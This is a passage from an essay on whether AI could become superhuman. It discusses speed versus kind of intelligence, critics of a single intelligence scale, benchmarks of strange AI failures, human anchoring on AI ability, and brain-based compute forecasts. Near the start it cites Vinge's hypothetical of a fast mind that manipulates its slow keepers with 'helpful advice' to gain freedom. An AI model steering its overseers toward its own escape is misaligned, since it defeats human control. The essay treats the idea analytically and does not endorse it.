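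The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguishes two ways of being superhuman. A mind with "weak superhumanity" thinks like a person but faster, which matches Bostrom's later speed form. To show that even this could be formidable, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He writes that over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

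Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a single human insight. He evidently thought not, though he added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. Hutter says more bluntly that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster.

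Deutsch can accept all of this, because he doesn't think dogs are universal explainers. He told Patel that a dog caught in a bush shakes itself until it gets free, with no idea of making its position worse for a moment in order to get out. A dog sped up a thousand times would just shake faster. A person sped up that much would keep finding new explanations, so the example applies to minds below the threshold and doesn't show whether there is another threshold above us.

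The argument then depends on where the threshold lies and whether there is only one. Patel thinks creativity may come in degrees. He described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, though it had never seen another cat do this, which looks like a theory followed by an experiment. In an essay the same January, he objected that Deutsch's hypothesis can't explain why some animals are smart. If creativity comes in degrees, there may be levels of it above ours.

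Deutsch attributes the cat's success to inherited programs, which can be very sophisticated. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets an arrangement of trees that no wolf has ever seen, and its genes still supply what it needs to steer round them. But he says no animal can tell a story. That is good evidence of a wide gap between animals and people, but it can't show that there is no similar gap above people, because we have never met anything that might be above it.

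Deutsch's account of prehistory also weakens the link between being universal and achieving much. He thinks our ancestors could create explanations before modern humans evolved, because they made clothes and campfires and understood what they were copying from their elders. There was then almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. If he is right, minds that can in principle create any explanation can still produce almost nothing new for most of their history.

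### When a difference in efficiency becomes a difference in kind

Deutsch treats speed as a minor matter that better equipment can fix. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) shows why that can be a mistake. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Aaronson writes that some of the differences in this work are so large that we have to regard them as differences in kind. His examples are the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible one, and between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

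Computer scientists usually draw the line between polynomial and exponential growth. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. An exponential method might take 2ⁿ steps, so each added digit doubles the work.

A computer can find any proof of up to 1,000 symbols by trying every possible string, but if each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are more than 10³⁰¹ strings to try. The universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. A method that needed only about n² steps for a proof of n symbols would find the same proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956 that if such a method existed, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions almost completely.

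Suppose a mind thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares arrived at. If it searches for proofs by trying every string, the extra speed lets it handle proofs only about 13 symbols longer, because each added symbol doubles the number of strings and 2¹³ is about 8,000. If it instead uses a method whose running time grows with the square of the proof's length, the same extra speed lets it handle proofs 100 times as long. A better method can therefore help more than almost any increase in speed.

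Aaronson's most extreme case is a giant table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits, with a suitable reply next to each. He supposes that two people would exchange no more than that before one decided that the other was conscious. The table would be too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, and a computer that only looked up replies in it could hold a conversation as well as any person.

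Judged only by what they can do in principle, this table and a human mind are equal. The mind is remarkable because it gets the same results with about a kilogram and a half of tissue.

Deutsch calls the move from tallying to positional numerals a jump to universality, but his example fits Aaronson's point surprisingly well, because the gain was in efficiency. Tallying could already represent any whole number. Positional numerals made the notation shorter, so that writing a million takes seven digits instead of a million strokes.

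He could still reply that an efficient method is just another program, which people can learn, as children learn long multiplication. Aaronson's argument shows that a difference in efficiency can amount to a difference in kind, but not that machines will find methods people can't use. Some problems may also have no efficient method for anyone. When Aaronson wrote, nearly all complexity theorists assumed that for many puzzles, finding a solution is far harder than checking one. Results about this kind of difficulty mostly concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and a good approximation often takes much less computation.

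Machines might have a method that works only with enormous memory or a very long chain of steps. A person could read a description of it and agree that it was correct, but would need a machine to run it.

### A speed-up from inside and from outside

Whether extra speed looks like extra intelligence also depends on what else speeds up. Hutter imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If engineers give the computer more power and the whole simulation runs faster, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up with them and they have the same thoughts in the same order. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down, and the people outside seem slower to them but no less intelligent.

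From outside, the same change looks dramatic. The observers see the simulated society speed up until they can no longer follow it. For a while they can record events and play them back slowly, falling further behind, but eventually their recorders can't keep up either. The inhabitants would also have good reason to compress their information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the observers would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

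The result changes if only the mind speeds up. The mind then has more time to think about each thing it observes, and should make better decisions. An observer would have reason to call it more intelligent, although it is running the same program. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much thought can extract from a fixed amount of evidence. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the mind more information for each decision and less time to think it over.

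Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly. He asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, but leaves the question open.

Hutter's slow-motion recordings suggest a way to distinguish minds that are merely faster from minds that are more intelligent. If the recorded minds are merely faster, a patient observer with a good enough recording should be able to work out what they are doing. Hutter expects this to succeed if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, which he thinks is unlikely. Deutsch would expect it to succeed even without such a limit, provided the observer had enough time and memory to learn what the recorded minds know.

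## The view that intelligence has no single scale or little room above us

Hutter and Deutsch disagree about how far a mind could surpass ours. Some critics think the question is confused because, in their view, intelligence has no single scale on which one mind could be ahead of another. Others accept a scale but place people near the top. Still others want to compare machines with people who have good tools, or deny that a machine will ever reach the human level. Writers often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

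### No single scale

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made the best-known case against a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium. He thinks people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius near the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine turning up the volume. To Kelly, this is the same mistake as picturing evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, because every living species, including the cockroach, has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. He also argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

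On this view a mind is a mixture of many abilities, and machines will have unfamiliar mixtures. Aircraft engineers similarly took inspiration from birds but built machines with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. Kelly expects machines to outperform us at many kinds of thinking, but says no single machine will outperform us at all of them. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so specialised minds will outperform one built for all purposes. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, since machines as a group run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, yet no one machine outdoes an average person at everything physical.

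The trade-off is real, but it applies when comparing a general machine with specialised ones. Kelly himself describes the human mind as a compromise too, and it evolved under tighter limits on size and energy than engineers face. A general machine could therefore outperform humans at every task, even if a specialised machine outperformed it at each one.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Measuring it with one number requires listing the possible tasks and weighting each one, and they think every way of doing so is arbitrary.

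Whether a machine or a person ranks as more intelligent can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and vision, each marked out of 100. A machine scores 99 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and a person scores 60 and 95. If both abilities count equally, the person ranks higher, by 77.5 to 69.5. If mathematics counts for 80% of the total, the machine ranks higher, by 87.2 to 67. The Legg–Hutter score gives a single ranking only because its definition fixes the weights, with simpler tasks counting for more.

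Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and makes odd mistakes even in fields where it excels. An image classifier, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such mistakes don't prove a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They also give little weight to a machine's IQ score, because the evidence linking such scores to other abilities comes only from humans.

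This view gives little reason to hope that machines will stay below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of their fellow philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent. All three agree with Yudkowsky that measuring AI against humans is misleading, but they object to using a single scale, whereas he thinks people make the scale too short.

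The best reply is that superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. Write *aᵢ* for the machine's score on task *i*, *bᵢ* for the person's, and *wᵢ* for the weight of that task. If the machine is ahead on every task, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for any positive weights at all. In the example, a machine that raised its vision score from 40 to 96 would beat the person however anybody weighted the two abilities. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes this case. So the missing scale makes many comparisons pointless without making that one meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's answer is that the case is unlikely to arise. As long as machines and brains have different designs, they expect people to keep some advantages.

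But a machine might matter enormously without being better than humans at everything. A commenter in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, an online discussion, usually presents the intelligence explosion as growth in one quantity, but thinks the argument is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. That seems right, because a system that was superb at AI research but very bad at folding laundry could still design its successor.

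### Easy questions that machines get wrong

Researchers can test whether today's AI is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. (The first author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not the essayist.) In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

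The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and absurd for a leading model to fail. The team then turned each question into a family of four versions with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout. To pass a family, a model must answer each version correctly four times out of four, for 16 right answers in all.

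On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On the stricter test, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks down this 73%, attributing 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting objects.

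The leader was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. It got 97.8% right on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. If its mistakes fell at random, it should have done much worse on the second measure:

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

The model passed far more than 70% of the families, so its mistakes must cluster in a few of them. We would expect this pattern from a system with particular blind spots, and it fits the idea of strange intelligence better than general carelessness would.

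In the same article, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below all five of the leading models. The selection of questions also favoured people, since at least one model had to get each starting question wrong and at least three of four raters had to get it right. With an error rate of about one in eleven, people would probably fail many families too if they had to give 16 correct answers. The exam is good evidence that models have peculiar weaknesses, but it does not show that the best ones are worse than people at easy questions overall.

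*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well models see, was released the same month and also supports the claim that abilities don't rise together. GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall score than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max but is worse at perceiving colour. Counting was the hardest skill. Counting accuracy stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as overall scores improved, and in an earlier round there were 61.8% of counting questions that no model solved.

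Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* accepts that AI is "spiky", but observes that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them. If that continues, there could be very few things left that only people do well, even if machines never come to resemble us.

### What "1,000 times smarter" could mean

Even if intelligence has a single scale, phrases such as "1,000 times smarter than a human" are hard to interpret. Such a ratio requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero, like length or weight. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water.

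An IQ score records where somebody stands among other people, so it is poorly suited to describing intelligence far above the human range. Test designers set the average score at 100 and make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread out. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher, and far fewer people than that are alive. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with.

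Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* finds the same assumption in the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If those resources are measured in FLOP and the logarithm is base 10, a model with 10²⁶ FLOP has an intelligence of 26, twice that of a model with 10¹³. If the same computation is measured in billions of FLOP, the scores become 17 and 4, which makes the larger model more than four times as intelligent. The gap is 13 either way, so Altman's rule might show how far one model is ahead of another, but not how many times smarter it is.

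The phrase makes sense if the speaker names something countable. A machine might finish the same work in a thousandth of the time, run as 1,000 copies, or learn a skill from a thousandth as many examples. It could do one of these without the others. Learning from fewer examples is close to what the researcher François Chollet means by intelligence.

### A ball that is already nearly round

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet wrote that researchers need a definition of intelligence that lets them compare two systems with each other and with people. But he objects to treating intelligence as an amount that can grow without limit. In a post that Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a learner turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations. He says this ratio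 has a maximum, and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

As Towell understands him, Chollet thinks people are already close to that maximum. He treats speed, memory and perfect recall as separate from intelligence, and thinks people can get most of the benefits of all three from tools.

Suppose an ideal learner could master some game after ten examples. If a person needs 12, a machine can save at most two examples. If a person needs 1,000, a machine could learn the game from a hundredth as many. The upper limit is the same in both cases. Chollet's conclusion depends on which case is closer to the truth, and the ball comparison doesn't show which one is.

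Kevin Kelly also reasons too quickly on this point. He notes that temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, infers that reason must have one too, and asks why we can't be at the maximum. We could be, but the existence of a limit gives no reason to think so. Racehorses, for example, run at a tiny fraction of the speed of light.

The most striking evidence for human efficiency is the amount of data that machines need. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Taking 10 trillion and 100 trillion as round cases,

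$$\frac{10^{13}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad \frac{10^{14}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 500{,}000$$

so a model reads 50,000 to 500,000 times as many words as a person takes in. The comparison leaves out everything people learn by seeing and touching, and whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand. Models also learn about far more subjects than any one person does. Even so, the gap is so large that people are probably much better learners than current models, as Chollet believes.

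But that compares people with machines and doesn't measure how far either is from the best possible learner. Towell names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical best, a mathematical method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out in full, and nobody has measured how close people come to it in general.

Hector Zenil of King's College London shares Chollet's belief in a maximum but sees room above us. He told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that superintelligence would mean flawlessly picking out the key features of data and predicting everything that isn't random. People can't predict everything that isn't random, so no human is superintelligent by this definition.

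Towell's own objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best across all possible problems. He infers that human thinking is well suited to the problems our ancestors faced and less so to others. The theorem is weak support for this because it averages over every conceivable problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to find, and a learner loses nothing by being bad at those. The more modest point that evolution shaped our learning for particular problems doesn't depend on the theorem.

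Chollet had also argued against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but on different grounds. He held that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain works as one part of a larger system that includes a body, a culture and other people, so a better brain alone would achieve little. This argument allows for enormous progress if the surroundings improve too, whereas the later argument sets a maximum for the learner even in perfect surroundings. Someone could consistently accept either argument and reject the other.

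Yudkowsky's institute answered Chollet's earlier essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The obvious difficulty for Chollet is that good surroundings aren't enough either. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, among books and people, does not learn to read. How much a creature can get from its surroundings also depends on its brain, and better machines might get more from the same libraries and laboratories than we do.

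### People with tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also object to comparing machines with an unaided brain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters and intelligence does not. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before writing, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with their ancestors, modern people are in a sense already superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to this power as earlier tools did.

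They admit that people are slow. In chess, a person using a strong program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they expect trained people to stay close to the best achievable results in fields such as forecasting and persuasion.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the assumption that machines have so little room to surpass trained people. Chess shows why the comparison with tools may not help Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A person using a chess program has great power to win games, but the program supplies all the skill. If most work came to resemble chess, people would keep their power only as long as the machines did what people wanted.

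A notebook, like Einstein's pencil, stores information without letting its owner think about all of it at once. Towell uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to make this point against Chollet. A protein's shape depends on how its many building blocks affect one another. AlphaFold succeeded in predicting these shapes after biologists had tried for decades with notebooks, databases and supercomputers and failed.

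Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool, so people with tools can now predict protein shapes. That is true, but if "people with tools" includes people with the most advanced AI, they will be able to do whatever the AI can do, however much smarter than them it is. We can learn about the AI from the comparison only if the people work without it. Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to the technology of 2010 for the same reason.

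In a joint statement later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't think tools would let people adapt to every machine, however capable. The two groups disagree mostly about how soon AI that can do everything people can will arrive.

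### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no program will ever reproduce what a human mind does. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms put mathematical models into practice. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, which mathematics can describe only in part. By a complex system they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They are strict materialists, so their argument does not rely on souls, and it does not depend on the speed of computers.

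The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The molecules in an undisturbed bottle of water behave this way, and those in a shaken bottle don't. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round:

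$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05 \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

After 100 rounds, players who each began with $100 would have about $13,150 on average, because a few would win enormous amounts. The typical player would have about 52 cents, so the average would be a very poor prediction of one player's result.

They argue that machine learning rests on a similar mistake. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but this guarantees good results later only if new situations come from the same distribution, that is, if the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Human life keeps producing new kinds of case, so even a model that does very well on everything it has seen is not guaranteed to cope with them.

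The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the model will fail. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and weather forecasters have only a partial model of it, but their forecasts are useful for days ahead. People have no guarantee either, since they also learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But the brain is a physical object, so they need to explain why only brains can do what they call impossible for machines.

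Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever obtain an adequate model of a brain. Deutsch's argument starts from the principle that a universal computer can imitate any physical object. They point out that this principle is a conjecture, and that a perfect simulation would have to start from the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It has less force against Carlsmith's estimates, which assume that a much coarser imitation would be enough, and very little against building something that works differently, just as engineers designed aircraft without an accurate model of a bird.

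They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. But a simulation that responded to events as well as a person does would already have human-level intelligence, whether or not it could forecast them.

Landgrebe and Smith also doubt the test results that people cite as evidence of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When researchers built a harder test, partly from private code, leading models at first solved about 23% of it, compared with more than 70% of the older one. But Landgrebe and Smith write that some of the drop came from the harder tasks, and that flaws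 in a test can't prove that the ability is missing.

AI's results in mathematics have contradicted one of their predictions, that tests with truly new material will show machines unable to cope with anything absent from their training data. AI has solved Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for about 60 years, and, as Noahpinion reports, has disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. A proof that nobody had found before cannot have been in the training data. Kelly and colleagues also mention a computer-checked treatment of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

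Landgrebe and Smith could reply by citing their distinction between complex systems and those that explicit equations can capture. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check every step of a proof, so success there may be weak evidence of how a machine would perform in a hospital ward or a negotiation. This reply would save the main thesis but make it much narrower, since a machine could then surpass every mathematician who ever lived without counting against it.

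Software is a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith, because programs have to work in a world that keeps changing. They blame AI-written code for outages and high maintenance costs, but they also call language models very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. They also concede that models keep making measurable progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. Slow progress on such tests is compatible with a limit above the current level, but it is not evidence that the limit is at the human level.

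## Do people judge machines by the human mind and brain?

Yudkowsky's complaint that people judge machines by human standards is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. Laboratory experiments show what people expect of a chatbot. Experts' predictions about AI, some of them based on calculations about the brain, offer a rougher test over a longer period.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, named anchoring and showed that people adjust their estimates too little from a starting number, even an arbitrary one. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45%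 among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median guess was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, and even the better group's median was about 18 times too low. Computing power also grows by repeated multiplication, so people who extrapolate from a few early steps may make the same mistake, although the experiment didn't test judgments about machines.

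Anchoring can make estimates too high as well as too low. If a bag of marbles is 90% red and each marble is put back after it is drawn, the chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 48%. If the bag is 10% red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven tries is 52%. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred betting on seven reds to a bet with a 50% chance of winning, and preferred the 50% bet to betting on at least one red. They chose the less likely event both times because their estimates stayed too close to the 90% and the 10%. People will likewise overestimate the chance that a project succeeds when every part has to work, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that could happen in any of several ways.

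Anchoring on the human mind should therefore lead someone to underestimate machines at tasks they do much better than people and overestimate them at tasks they do much worse.

### What people expect of a chatbot

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that problems they find hard are also hard for a machine. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But its mistakes were unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the questions both among those that nearly everybody could do and among those that most people got wrong.

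The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's chance of success on ten questions each, and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants earned money for accurate predictions. Those judging ChatGPT expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Its true rate was about 80% on both, so they overestimated it on the easiest questions and underestimated it on the hardest.

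Dreyfuss and Raux express this as a formula. Write δ_H for a task's difficulty for humans and δ_A for its difficulty for AI. The difficulty that somebody attributes to the AI is then

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the person projects human difficulty onto the machine. Suppose that a task's difficulty is 80 for people and 20 for the AI. Somebody with λ = 0.5 will treat it as a task of difficulty 50. This is anchoring on the human case, since the person starts from human difficulty and moves only part of the way to the truth.

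The data also suggest that people forecast ChatGPT's results much as they would forecast those of somebody who is good at mathematics, which is very near the picture of AI as one clever person. On average, participants thought ChatGPT would succeed 80% of the time and a random person 64%. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who had the highest opinion of the random person. Their predictions about that person fell by 0.35 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, while predictions about ChatGPT fell by 0.32, and the overall levels were also close.

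Participants also drew conclusions from single answers. Each saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and then revised a prediction about another, difficult one. Success on a hard question raised their estimates about 13 percentage points more than success on a question 80 points lower in difficulty. Failure on an easy question lowered their estimates more than failure on a hard one, though this effect was about half as strong. This is a sensible way to judge pupils, because a pupil who can do calculus can nearly always add, but it works badly for a system whose failures don't match what people find difficult.

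A chatbot's human manner seems to strengthen the habit. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices about whether to give a question to a person or to an AI. People did better on one set of questions (78% to 66%) and the AI did better on the other (66% to 23%), so dividing the work was best. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every question and 55% divided the work correctly. When the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box", the shares were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 members, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

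The same habit can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were errors a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but trust fell 75% further among the parents shown the strange ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents shown strange answers chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those shown errors a person might make. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so some parents probably rejected a tool that would have helped them.

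*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a larger survey on subjects well beyond mathematics, with 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. When the researchers had paired the questions at random, participants usually kept their original estimate. For instance, knowing that a model can answer a question about a television sitcom does little to change people's beliefs about its arithmetic.

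The team trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it in place of human participants to test eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it would for a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last. People who saw it do well became too confident about what else it could do. But the eight scores on this stricter measure ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they depend on how well BERT predicts people's responses.

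People showed this overconfidence about Llama-2, one of the models tested. Its correct answer to an economics problem about income and spending made them more confident that it could do a short sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

Two other studies also found that people overestimate AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study of how people judge themselves, other humans and AI agents, reported that participants rated AI agents too highly relative to themselves.

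People also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 24 simple tasks that a person can finish in under five minutes and found that people overestimate how much AI helps with them. In these experiments, then, overestimates are at least as common as underestimates.

All of this research concerns existing systems, since the researchers needed real results to compare with people's expectations. It therefore can't show whether people underestimate how capable machines could become. People's habit of expecting abilities to rise and fall together, as they tend to in humans, could make their guesses about that limit too low or too high. They may decide that machines will never do science after seeing a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry", or that a chatbot can run a company after seeing it pass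 a business school exam.

The experiments also used old models. Today's models would do far better on school mathematics, but the strange failures that Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that a task's difficulty for people is still an unreliable guide to its difficulty for models.

### Forecasts that start from the brain

Some researchers have turned the picture of AI as a brain-sized computer into a forecast. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

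$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense once hardware that powerful cost about $1,000. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted this would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two evenly matched. But he gave no independent evidence for that efficiency, so the agreement only weakly supports his estimate.

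The estimate also depends on the choice to scale by size. Moravec put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 instead of 100,000, so the estimate for the brain would be only 10¹² instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate by neuron count of 10¹³.

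Moravec's forecast of computing power held up well. A single Rubin chip does about 175 times as many operations per second as he thought a brain needed, though it costs far more than $1,000. But his calculation leaves out the computation needed to train the software.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI whose effect on the world would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She based this estimate on several "biological anchors", quantities of computation taken from nature. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Epoch AI explains the method step by step.

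The lifetime anchor treats a person's first 32 years as one long training run. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Software may learn much less efficiently than a brain. With an allowance of 1,000 for that, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra considered even this too low because it implied a substantial chance that a training run about the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would be enough to transform the world. She settled on a median of 10²⁸ and gave the anchor little weight.

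Cotra put most of the weight on three anchors based on an artificial neural network with about the processing power of a brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how much experience the network needs before it is possible to tell whether a change has helped. The horizon might be one second for predicting the next word and several years for running a company. The table gives Cotra's medians and weights.

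| Anchor | What it takes as the training run | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, 1 second to 17 minutes per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
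| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

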